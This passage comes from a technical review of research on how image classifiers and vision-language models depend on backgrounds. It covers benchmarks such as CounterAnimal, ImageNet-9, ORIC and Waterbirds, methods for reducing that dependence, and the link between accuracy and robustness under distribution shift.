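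Rubinstein and colleagues also ran the grey-background test on the other CLIP models in Wang and colleagues' study, and all of them still had a drop of more than 5 points. The drop hardly changed for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B (about 10 points) and a ViT-H/14 trained on the filtered collection DFN-5B (about 6 points). Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds contribute to the drop but may not be its main cause, and that the hard photographs may simply be about 8 to 10 points harder.

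The remaining 8.5 points are only a rough measure of the effect of everything other than the background. When Rubinstein and colleagues used a weaker segmentation method, 12.7 points remained, so a better method than their main one might have left fewer than 8.5. Cutting out an animal is also harder when it blends into its surroundings, which may happen more often in the hard group. The 8.5 points could also be too low, because cropping and enlarging evens out differences in the animals' size, and some of the 6.5 points that disappeared may have come from size rather than background.

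Another possible flaw, which seems minor, is how the researchers chose cut-outs. The segmentation model proposes several per photograph, and they kept the one for which CLIP gave the correct label the highest probability. This could favour a piece of telltale background over the animal. In a check on 100 composite images of birds, this method chose something other than the bird only five times. When the researchers chose cut-outs without using the correct label, the remaining drop was 8.8 points, almost the same as when they used it.

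If masking is a fair test, it gives better evidence than the raw drops that stronger models are more robust to changed backgrounds. The background would account for about 6.5 points of the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but almost none of the drop for the two models trained on filtered data, which are also more accurate on CounterAnimal. The rest of their drop would come from photographs that are hard for other reasons.

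Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion by examining CLIP's errors. Their method groups the patches of an image into regions and hides one region at a time from CLIP. The more this weakens the image's match with a caption, the more important they consider the region. They call an error background-driven if the regions that support the wrong answer lie mostly outside the object.

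Agarwal and colleagues applied this to a CLIP ViT-B/16, which misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. They therefore explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In about 60% of its mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

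This probably understates the effect of backgrounds. The method shows what supports the wrong answer, but not why that answer scored higher than the right one. A spotted coat may support "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally, so open grassland in the background could be enough to make the model choose "cheetah". Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar animals, because most of the support for "cheetah" comes from the coat. Masking the background would reveal its influence, which may be why Rubinstein and colleagues found a larger effect.

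The results for individual animals also suggest that something besides scenery affects accuracy. Whiptail lizards are easy to classify on bare earth and hard to classify when the background is a person, which probably often means a hand holding the lizard. A ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M classified 69.5% of the bare-earth photographs correctly, but only 13.0% of those with a person. This drop of 56.5 points is almost the same as that of the much smaller model used to select the photographs. For garter snakes, the larger model's accuracy dropped by 67.4 points, compared with 48.3 for the smaller model.

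### The same objects on 20 backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues built a second test set, COVAR, to control factors that CounterAnimal does not. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds, including a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. This gave 33,000 images. They also made versions with a different object size, position, orientation or viewpoint.

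A CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the images with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Three classes lost little or nothing, while three others lost more than 50 points. The editing may have caused some of this loss, and COVAR has no equivalent of Mixed-Same to control for it.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared 18 models, including versions of CLIP and the related SigLIP. Accuracy on the new backgrounds ranged from 47.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 65.2% for a ViT-H trained on DFN-5B. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones with the same training data. But the paper does not list each model's accuracy on the original photographs, so we can't tell whether the stronger models lost less accuracy when the background changed or were just more accurate on both sets of images.

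The results for errors are less encouraging. The background caused 14.0% of the weakest model's mistakes and 15.9% of the strongest model's. Because the strongest model made fewer mistakes, its background-driven errors affected only 5.5% of all images, compared with 7.3% for the weakest. Across the 18 models, however, the rank correlation between accuracy and this rate is only −0.43, which could be due to chance. SigLIP 2 models did worse on this measure than their accuracy would suggest. One got 63.3% of the images right, but the background caused a quarter of its mistakes.

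Among the three LAION-2B models, size had almost no effect on how often the background caused errors. The rate was 6.8% of images for ViT-L/14, 6.5% for ViT-H/14 and 6.8% for ViT-bigG/14. When Agarwal and colleagues made the objects smaller, the rates rose to 24.8%, 23.3% and 21.7%, which gave the larger models a small advantage.

### Chatbots and objects that do not fit the scene

Newer vision-language models combine an image encoder, often one from CLIP, with a language model that answers questions about the picture. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible names for each animal. MiniGPT-4 got 48.0% of the easy photographs right and lost 8.3 points on the hard ones, while LLaVA-1.5 got 40.1% right and lost 10.0. On the same task, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 got 86.4% right and lost 14.3. Both newer models were much less accurate than CLIP but lost less, even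 on the probit scale. This runs against the usual trend and is another reason not to compare drops between different kinds of model.

Natural photographs are a poor test of models trained on image and text, according to *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), because most show things in their usual combinations. A correct answer could come either from the image or from knowing what is likely to be there. In *ORIC* (2025), a separate project from Li's 2026 study of background pairings, Li, Ling and colleagues therefore looked for questions where the scene suggests the wrong answer.

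ORIC tests whether models can tell if a particular object is in an ordinary COCO photograph. To find objects that are present but unexpected, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger things in a photograph and asked whether a smaller one was likely to be there too. They kept the smaller object if GPT-5 answered no, as with a train in an office. To find objects that are absent but expected, they used CLIP to pick missing objects that suited a similar scene, such as a ball on a baseball field. The benchmark has 1,000 questions of each kind.

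Li and colleagues first ran a small trial in which they kept the photographs the same and changed only the object in the question. Four models answered 96% to 100% of 50 ordinary questions correctly, but only 56% to 60% of 50 questions about objects that did not fit the scene, where guessing would give 50%. The trial is too small to rank the models, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

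The full benchmark is less extreme. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about randomly chosen objects and to questions that go against the scene, separately for present and absent objects. GPT-5 is the August 2025 version.

| Model | Present, random | Present, unexpected | Absent, random | Absent, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0 | 74.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 |
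| GPT-5 | 81.5 | 71.9 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.9 | 68.8 | 97.8 | 81.8 |
| Emu3 | 67.3 | 48.8 | 97.3 | 81.2 |

When the object is present, models that do better on random questions also lose fewer points on unexpected ones. Qwen3-VL loses 8.7 points and Emu3 loses 18.5, and the order of the models is almost the same on the probit scale. The pattern is weaker when the object is absent. All four models score 96% to 98% on random objects and lose 12 to 16 points when the object suits the scene.

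Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark is a poor guide to these losses. Li and colleagues also tested 18 vision-language models on POPE, an established set of similar questions in which the objects mostly fit the scene. Thirteen did clearly better than guessing, and nine of these scored similarly on POPE (86% to 89%) but ranged from 66% to 80% on ORIC. GPT-5 fell from 88.6% on POPE to 78.8% on ORIC, Qwen3-VL from 88.0% to 79.6%, and Emu3 from 86.7% to 65.8%. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between accuracy on POPE and the loss on ORIC is −0.43, which is not statistically significant.

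ORIC's objects are smaller on average than POPE's, which explains some but not all of the loss. GPT-5 recognised 94.3% of large objects in POPE and 84.3% in ORIC, and it also recognised fewer of the small and medium-sized objects in ORIC than in POPE.

ORIC has the same selection problem as CounterAnimal. GPT-5 helped choose the unexpected objects, so the questions may be especially hard for GPT-5. It scored about one point lower than Qwen3-VL, a much smaller model, but this is weak evidence about which of them handles unusual scenes better. The context in ORIC includes other objects as well as the background, and the models answer yes or no instead of naming the main object. The results show that the scene can still mislead strong models, but they do not measure a background gap.

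*CounterCount* (2026) reports a related weakness. It tests whether models count what is in a picture or give the number that is usual for the subject. On average, 16 vision-language models were right on 91.6% of normal images and 49.5% of images in which the number had been changed, and most of their wrong answers were the usual number. Prompting the models to reason first made them rely more on the image. On ORIC, however, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell slightly, from 79.6% to 78.5%, when it was prompted to think step by step. Further training on 600 ORIC-style questions raised its accuracy to 82.9%.

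## What besides accuracy changes background dependence?

Two networks in the ImageNet-9 study share the ResNet-50 design and have almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but one loses more than twice as much accuracy as the other when the background changes. One had already been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Xiao and colleagues trained the other on ImageNet-9L, the larger set of photographs from the nine broad classes. The table shows this pair and a second pair with the wider WRN-50x2 design. The gap is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

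| Network | Training data | Original | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-9L | 96.3 | 43.6 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| WRN-50x2 | ImageNet | 95.8 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| WRN-50x2 | ImageNet-9L | 97.2 | 45.1 | 90.6 | 78.0 | 12.6 |

The 8.3-point difference between the ResNet-50 gaps is nearly seven times its standard error, so random variation in the choice of test images can't explain it. A ceiling effect can't explain it either, because the gaps also differ on the probit scale (0.21 and 0.58).

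But the ResNet-50 with the larger gap, the one trained on nine classes, does almost as well as the other on random backgrounds (75.6% against 76.3%). Almost all of the difference between their gaps comes from Mixed-Same, where the background fits the object and the network trained on nine classes scores 7.6 points higher. With the wider design, the network trained on nine classes also has the larger gap, but it scores 5 points higher on random backgrounds. A smaller gap therefore doesn't guarantee more correct answers when the background is misleading, because it can also mean that a network gains less when the background is helpful.

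The comparison is not perfectly controlled. A network trained on ImageNet-9L can only output one of the nine classes, while an ImageNet network can also output any of the 630 labels outside them, which counts as an error. This probably lowers the ImageNet networks' scores on both kinds of composite, and it makes their background-only scores hard to compare with those of the ImageNet-9L networks.

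### Attempts to explain the difference

Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that ImageNet's finer classes force a network to rely on the object, because the background may help to tell a dog from a fish but is little help in telling a beagle from a bloodhound. They built a version of the nine-class data with exactly 16 ImageNet classes in each broad class, then trained networks on the same images with labels ranging from all 144 classes to just the nine. The network trained on the finest labels had a gap of 13.3 points, 2.3 points smaller than the network trained on the coarsest, and was slightly less accurate on the original photographs.

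The other explanation was the amount of training data. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on sets ranging from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9. More data improved accuracy on every test set but barely changed the gap.

The study's full results appear to contradict this. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9 has a gap of 20.2 points, while the one trained on ImageNet-9L, with four times as many photographs, has a gap of 14.3. But the second network is far more accurate, and on the probit scale the gaps are 0.55 and 0.58. The extra data made the network more accurate overall without changing how it handles backgrounds.

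Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny alterations chosen to make it fail so that it learns to resist them, did not help either. Of everything Xiao and colleagues tried, only training on random backgrounds brought the gap well below that of the ImageNet network. They called the cause an "empirical mystery" and suggested that the photographs of other classes in ImageNet might matter. Some of these classes are scenery, such as "seashore" and "alp". Learning to label the seashore as its own class might make a network less likely to rely on water to identify a ship, but they did not test this.

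### Adding noise to the object or the background

ImageNet-9 compares networks on composites, whereas Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added noise to parts of intact photographs. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, including ships, birds, cats and trucks, and paid workers to outline the objects, creating a dataset called RIVAL10. For each test photograph, they added random noise to only the object's pixels, then to only the background's, at seven strengths with ten trials each.

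A network that depends mainly on the object should lose more accuracy when the noise is on the object. Moayeri and colleagues express this as *relative foreground sensitivity* (RFS). If *a*_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, *a*_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and *ā* is the average of the two, then

RFS = (*a*_bg − *a*_fg) / (2 min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*)).

Suppose a network classifies 80% of images correctly when the background is noisy and 60% when the object is noisy. The average is 70%, so the accuracies could be at most 60 points apart (100% and 40%). The score is the actual difference divided by this maximum, 0.2 / (2 × 0.3), or about 0.33. If the two accuracies were swapped, it would be −0.33. A network that is more robust to noise, with accuracies of 95% and 85%, has a smaller difference but a higher score, 0.5, because an average of 90% allows a difference of at most 20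 points.

Moayeri and colleagues took networks with different designs and training, froze everything they had learned and trained only a new last layer to name the ten classes. All the networks then got more than 90% of the ordinary test photographs right, so none of them was a poor classifier. Their sensitivity still varied widely:

- Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores, far below ordinary ResNets. The size of the alterations used in training made little difference.
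- SimCLR, a ResNet-50 that learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, had the next lowest.
- CLIP models also tended to score lower than networks of the same type that learned from labels.
- DeiT, a vision transformer trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, scored much lower than ViT, which has the same basic design but also learned from a larger ImageNet collection.

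Some of these results fit the idea that less accurate networks depend more on backgrounds. On ordinary RIVAL10 photographs, the ResNet-50 with the stronger adversarial training got 93.8% right and SimCLR 93.9%, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The DeiT results do not fit, because the DeiT models as a group had lower foreground sensitivity than the ViT models, even though DeiT was slightly more accurate at each of the three sizes tested (99.74% against 99.64% for the largest). These accuracies are weak evidence, though, because many of the test photographs came from ImageNet's training set and the networks had already been trained on them.

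Moayeri and colleagues suspect that DeiT's heavy data augmentation made it more sensitive to backgrounds. Data augmentation means altering the training photographs, for example by cropping or recolouring them, to get more variety from the same data. DeiT relies on augmentation because it trains on fewer photographs. The difference in training data could also be the cause, and the comparison can't separate the two.

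Unlike a misleading background, a noisy one doesn't suggest another class. A network could still score poorly on it, either because the network relies on the background or because noise anywhere in the image disrupts its predictions. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR again lost the most accuracy, while the transformers did well.

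### Ships, birds and patch size

The kind of object also mattered a great deal. In several networks of about the same size, noise on the background often hurt recognition of ships and birds more than noise on the object did. ViT was an exception, with high foreground sensitivity for every class shown. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the predictions highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds.

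These maps can be a poor guide to how networks differ. Their average overlap with the objects was about the same for all the networks, even though foreground sensitivity varied widely. A network whose map highlights the ship therefore might not recognise the ship without the water.

Among vision transformers, background dependence varied with patch size. Moayeri and colleagues found lower foreground sensitivity in ViTs with patches of 32 by 32 pixels than in those with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. ViT-B/32 also lost more accuracy than ViT-B/16 on the CounterAnimal photographs. A large patch is more likely to contain both object and background, which may make them harder to separate.

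Comparisons between families of networks are less consistent. On ImageNet-9, *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) found ViT more robust than BiT, a family of large convolutional networks, but less robust than an ordinary ResNet-50, which is also convolutional. The paper suggests this is because cutting an image into simple patches loses local structure. The categories "transformer" and "convolutional network" seem too broad to predict how much a model relies on the background.

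### Same network and data, different training objective

SimCLR and CLIP both score low, so *contrastive* training may increase background dependence. Contrastive training teaches a network to give matching items similar representations and mismatched items different ones. In CLIP, the items are photographs and captions. A network can learn to match them partly by recognising the scene, since a caption about a beach helps to identify a beach photograph whatever is standing on the beach.

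Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, made a much more controlled comparison. They trained three ViT-B/16 networks on the same 92 million or so captioned images and changed only the objective. One used InfoNCE, the loss behind CLIP. Another used SigLIP's loss, which classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not. The third used LeVLJEPA, which trains without mismatched pairs by predicting the caption's representation from the image's and the reverse.

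The researchers then froze the networks, trained a last layer on the original ImageNet-9 photographs and tested it on composites. The table gives accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points. "ImageNet" is the accuracy of a last layer trained on all 1,000 classes.

| Objective | ImageNet | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Probit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 65.8 | 96.0 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 12.1 | 0.50 |
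| SigLIP | 66.3 | 96.4 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 11.1 | 0.46 |
| LeVLJEPA | 65.4 | 97.0 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 11.3 | 0.51 |

Kuhn and colleagues' comparison of LeVLJEPA, InfoNCE and SigLIP does not clearly show that the training objective affects background dependence. They conclude that LeVLJEPA is less sensitive to backgrounds, because its accuracy falls by 17.2 points from the original photographs to Mixed-Rand, compared with 18.7 for InfoNCE and 18.1 for SigLIP. But those drops include accuracy lost to the pasting itself. When the gap is measured from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, which controls for pasting, SigLIP has the smallest gap in points, and LeVLJEPA has the largest on the probit scale. These gaps differ by no more than about one point, which is roughly their standard error.

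LeVLJEPA gets the most composites right on both kinds of background, but it is the least accurate of the three on ImageNet when the networks choose among captions without further training. It scores 42.5%, against 47.3% for InfoNCE and 50.8% for SigLIP. Accuracy measured this way would have been a poor predictor of which network handles random backgrounds best.

All three gaps are closer to those of the networks trained on ImageNet-9L than to the 6.0 points of the ImageNet ResNet-50, although the three networks learned from far more images than the ImageNet-9L networks. Like the ImageNet-9L networks, they had a last layer trained to separate nine broad classes in photographs where the scenery is a good clue. This is only weak evidence that such training affects the gap, because the networks also differ in design and in most of their training.

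### Training on random backgrounds

The most direct way to reduce background dependence is to train on images whose backgrounds don't help predict the label. Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on different versions of ImageNet-9, each with about 45,000 images, and tested every network on every version. The table shows accuracies in percent for four of these versions.

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Only-BG-T |
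|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 |

Training on Mixed-Rand instead of the original photographs raised accuracy by 22.3 points on Mixed-Next and by 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand (17.3 in the paper's text, 18.0 in its table). The background gap disappeared, and the network could barely classify images from their backgrounds alone.

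Training with uninformative backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. The network trained on Mixed-Same, whose backgrounds do fit the objects, scored only 75.0%. About 11 of the 12.7 points lost therefore seem to come from training on cut-outs and tiled scenery instead of real photographs, and only 1.8 from making the background uninformative. Cleaner composites might avoid much of the larger loss.

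The network in the last row was trained on Mixed-Next, where the background is always misleading in the same way. It did best on Mixed-Next and badly everywhere else, because it had learned that a background from one class means an object from the class before. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone was below the 11% expected from guessing. Adding objects on unusual backgrounds isn't enough to reduce background dependence if those backgrounds follow a consistent pattern.

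Researchers now use this kind of training to produce networks that differ in background dependence. *DECAF*, the 2026 test of an explanation method, fine-tuned six network designs on the original photographs, Mixed-Rand, Mixed-Next and objects on black backgrounds.

Retraining only the last layer of a trained network can also reduce its background dependence. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) does this with data in which the spurious clue, here the background, no longer predicts the class. For a ViT-B/16 trained on the larger ImageNet collection, this slightly lowered accuracy on the original ImageNet-9 photographs but greatly improved it on Mixed-Rand, on objects against black and on objects pasted onto paintings. The network's features evidently contained enough information about the objects, but the old last layer gave the background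 too much weight. Retraining did not help with ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, where the background is not the main difficulty.

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, instead tried to direct the network's attention to the object. They fine-tuned vision transformers on a fairly small number of photographs with outlined objects, rewarding the models when the pixels that influenced the answer lay inside the outline. This improved accuracy on several shifted test sets. The accuracy gain is better evidence than the improved maps of influential pixels, because such maps separated the networks poorly in RIVAL10.

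### Automated background swapping

These methods need either outlines for the objects or examples in which the usual pairing of object and background is broken. Both can be expensive. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduced the work to labelling a few hundred photographs. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has three steps:

1. A small network learns to mark which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain the object, then marks them in every training photograph.
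2. Image-filling software removes the object and paints in the missing scenery.
3. During training, each object goes onto a randomly chosen background, after random changes to its size, position and angle.

The main test is Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the birds are on matching scenery, and only 56 waterbirds are on land. *Worst-group accuracy* is a classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and scenery, so it reveals failures that a high average could hide. One annotator took a little over four hours to label the 287 images that the method needed.

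Roder and Schweighofer also removed all the mismatched birds from the training set. The table gives accuracies in percent for a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs. "Worst" is worst-group accuracy and "average" is accuracy over all test images.

| Training | Worst, 5% mismatched | Average, 5% mismatched | Worst, none mismatched | Average, none mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
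| Heavy augmentation | 74.3 | 87.4 | 15.9 | 61.5 |
| Last layer retrained | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

Retraining the last layer works well when there are some images of birds on mismatched backgrounds to learn from, but fails without them. AutoBackSwap hardly needs such images because it makes its own. An earlier method that uses exact outlines of every training object came closest to AutoBackSwap, with a worst-group accuracy of 79.1% when the training set had no mismatched images.

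Heavy augmentation increased background dependence. It combined colour changes with *mixup*, which blends two photographs, and *CutMix*, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and splits the label between them by area. DeiT's training also uses both mixing techniques, so this result supports Moayeri and colleagues' suspicion. A plausible reason is that a pasted rectangle showing only water still counts towards the label "waterbird". Roder and Schweighofer ruled out simple undertraining, since accuracy on validation images was about the same with and without the heavy augmentation. With a vision transformer, however, heavy augmentation raised worst-group accuracy from 63.1% to 66.0% when some birds had mismatched backgrounds, but this difference was well within the variation between runs.

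When swapping backgrounds, filling the hole with the average colour of the scenery instead of using image-filling software lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Marking too much background as object did little harm, but leaving out parts of the bird hurt a lot.

On Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training in five of six versions of the test, in one case from 34.5% to 72.5%. In the easiest version it made almost no difference (88.9% against 89.1%). The method can't help when the misleading clue is part of the object, and it sometimes puts objects in impossible places, which might cause new errors in other applications.

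### Making the network's description ignore the background

AutoBackSwap has to run again for each new task. Zaazou and Thomas instead tried to remove the background's influence before training the network on a specific task. They paste an object onto many random backgrounds and average the network's representations of the resulting images. Only the object stays the same across these images, so the average mostly represents the object. They then train the network to produce that average representation whenever the object appears, whatever the background.

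One test of the treatment used a version of Waterbirds with no birds on mismatched backgrounds in the training set. An ordinary CLIP ViT-B/16 with a new last layer had a worst-group accuracy of 24.5%, which rose to 91.8% after the treatment.

Much of this gain comes from training on birds placed on random backgrounds. A control network trained on the same composites with ordinary labels reached 71.4%. The remaining 20 points or so are better evidence for the method itself. Fifty different cut-out birds worked nearly as well as about 5,000, provided each appeared on enough backgrounds. The treated networks also improved on real photographs, gaining more than 10 points of worst-group accuracy on two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal.

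Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that the method reduces the network's ability to recognise backgrounds. That may be acceptable for a bird classifier, but not for a general-purpose model that also has to identify where a photograph was taken.

### Removing the background before classification

The last option is to change the network's input and leave the network as it is. Rubinstein and colleagues do this with OCCAM, the method they used on CounterAnimal, which cuts out objects and places them on a grey background. It needs no training. A photograph usually gives several cut-outs, so OCCAM also has to select one for CLIP to classify.

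Choosing the cut-out is the hard part. In their main results, as on CounterAnimal, the researchers used the correct label to choose it. This shows how well the method could work, but the correct label isn't known in practice. They also tried a version that needs no labels, in which five CLIP models classify every cut-out and the method picks the one with the highest confidence. The table compares the two versions for a CLIP ViT-L/14, giving worst-group accuracy (%) for Waterbirds and UrbanCars and ordinary accuracy (%) for the other two datasets.

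| Test | Whole image | Cut-out chosen without the label | Cut-out chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

UrbanCars places cars in town or country scenes with a second, misleading object. ImageNet-D uses an image generator to put objects in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool. Without the correct label, the method still helps a lot on ImageNet-D, but it makes CLIP worse on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, exact outlines of the birds drawn in advance gave 96.7%, so a good enough way of finding the bird would do about as well as using the label.

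The whole-image result for Waterbirds also shows that CLIP's accuracy can depend heavily on the class names it is given. Rubinstein and colleagues had the model choose among bird species names and then sorted its answer into land or water, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.6%. Roder and Schweighofer gave a much larger CLIP model only the names "landbird" and "waterbird", and its worst-group accuracy was 31.5%. The models and their training data also differ, but the labels are the most likely reason for such a large gap. "Waterbird" describes a place as well as an animal, so a picture of water matches it well. Finer classes seem to have helped far more here than in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

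Even instructing a model to ignore the background can help. Roder and Schweighofer gave this instruction to Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% on Waterbirds. Its accuracy was significantly lower without the instruction.

### Does robustness have to cost benchmark accuracy?

Backgrounds usually fit the object, so a classifier that ignores them should lose some accuracy on an ordinary benchmark. The loss can be small, and it shrinks as the classifier gets better at recognising objects. In the model with two sources of evidence, ignoring the background lowers accuracy on matching photographs by 2.7 points for Model A but only about 0.15 points for Model B, which recognises objects much better.

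The experiments are roughly consistent with this. Xiao and colleagues' networks, trained from scratch on 45,000 images, lost about 13 points on ordinary photographs, though most of that loss came from the compositing. The ViT with the retrained last layer, which started from features learned on a far larger collection, lost only a little.

In at least one case, accuracy and robustness improved together. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) removed or swapped backgrounds while training networks on unlabeled photographs. All the learning methods tested then did much better on ImageNet-9, especially with misleading backgrounds, and some outperformed a network trained with labels. They also did better on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of ordinary test photographs for the same 1,000 classes. A network trained without labels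 can match two copies of a photograph by their scenery alone, so changing the background may have made it learn more about the object.

The rise in average accuracy with AutoBackSwap is weaker evidence that a classifier can become more robust without losing accuracy elsewhere. Birds on mismatched backgrounds make up a much larger share of the Waterbirds test images than of the training images, so any method that helps with them also raises the average. Roder and Schweighofer did not measure accuracy on ImageNet, and Rubinstein and colleagues tested OCCAM on datasets designed to reveal reliance on the background. Janouskova and colleagues did find that accuracy on ordinary photographs fell when a classifier saw only the object.

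## Is this one case of a general link between accuracy and robustness?

A changed background is one kind of distribution shift. Others include photographs from a new camera, country or year, and photographs with blur or noise. If classifiers with higher benchmark accuracy do better under most of these shifts, their better results on changed backgrounds may have little to do with backgrounds in particular.

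### Accuracy on the line

An early sign of a general link came from ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs for the ImageNet classes that Recht and colleagues published in 2019. They followed the original collection procedure closely, but the small differences that remained changed classifiers' accuracies substantially. Even so, a classifier's accuracy on the new photographs was almost exactly a linear function of its accuracy on the old ones.

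In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested how widely this holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. They trained each model on images from one source, then tested it on new images from that source and on images from a different one. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale.

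The table shows some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
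| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | The same objects with changed light and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera traps, after training on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps only | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

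Most models lost accuracy under the shift, but their ordinary accuracy predicted how much. Training for longer, changing a network's settings or using anywhere from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images affected both ordinary and shifted accuracy, but the linear relationship between them stayed the same.

The camera traps come closest to a test of changed backgrounds, because each camera has its own scenery, though angle and lighting also differ. Their results also fit the line least well. Networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on camera-trap photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may help a network classify photographs from new cameras.

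Under some shifts, models' accuracies on familiar and shifted images did not fall along a line. In Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals, the task is to decide whether an image contains a tumour. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accuracy on images from a new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this scatter. The linear fit was also poor (R² = 0.44) when Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images.

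### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a two-class model in which an image is a list of *d* numbers. The numbers are normally distributed around a centre *μ* for one class and −*μ* for the other, with standard deviation *σ*. The shift replaces *μ* with *αμ* + *β*Δ and *σ* with *γσ*, where Δ is a random vector of length 1.

A linear classifier with weights *θ* is correct on a share Φ(*θ*·*μ* / (*σ*|*θ*|)) of the original images. Putting in the shifted centre and standard deviation gives, on the probit scale,

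shifted accuracy = (*α*/*γ*) × original accuracy + (*β*/(*γσ*)) × (*θ*·Δ / |*θ*|).

The first term is a straight line with slope *α*/*γ*, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers and would scatter them around the line. But when *d* is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any weights chosen independently of it, so this term is small, with a typical size proportional to 1/√*d*.

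In one simulation, Miller and colleagues set *d* = 100,000, *α* = 0.7, *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 1. If *σ* is also 1, there is a 95% probability that the second term is below about 0.0043 for a given classifier. Accuracy then falls under the shift from 90% to about 81.5%, or from 97.7% to about 91.9%.

The model also predicts some exceptions. The line can break down if the shift adds noise that varies differently from the original data. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Classifiers trained on other data may lie above the line, because that data can contain information about the shift. The line can also fail if someone who knows the classifiers chooses Δ to lower their accuracy.

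Swapping backgrounds resembles that last case, even when nobody is trying to fool a particular model. The swap reverses a clue that nearly every classifier has learned to use, so the change is not in a random direction. *θ*·Δ can therefore be far from zero, and the theory gives no reason to expect a line.

### Effective robustness

If accuracy under a distribution shift normally rises with in-distribution accuracy, a rise in both does not show that a model has become unusually robust. *Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that the linear trend across models predicts from its in-distribution accuracy.

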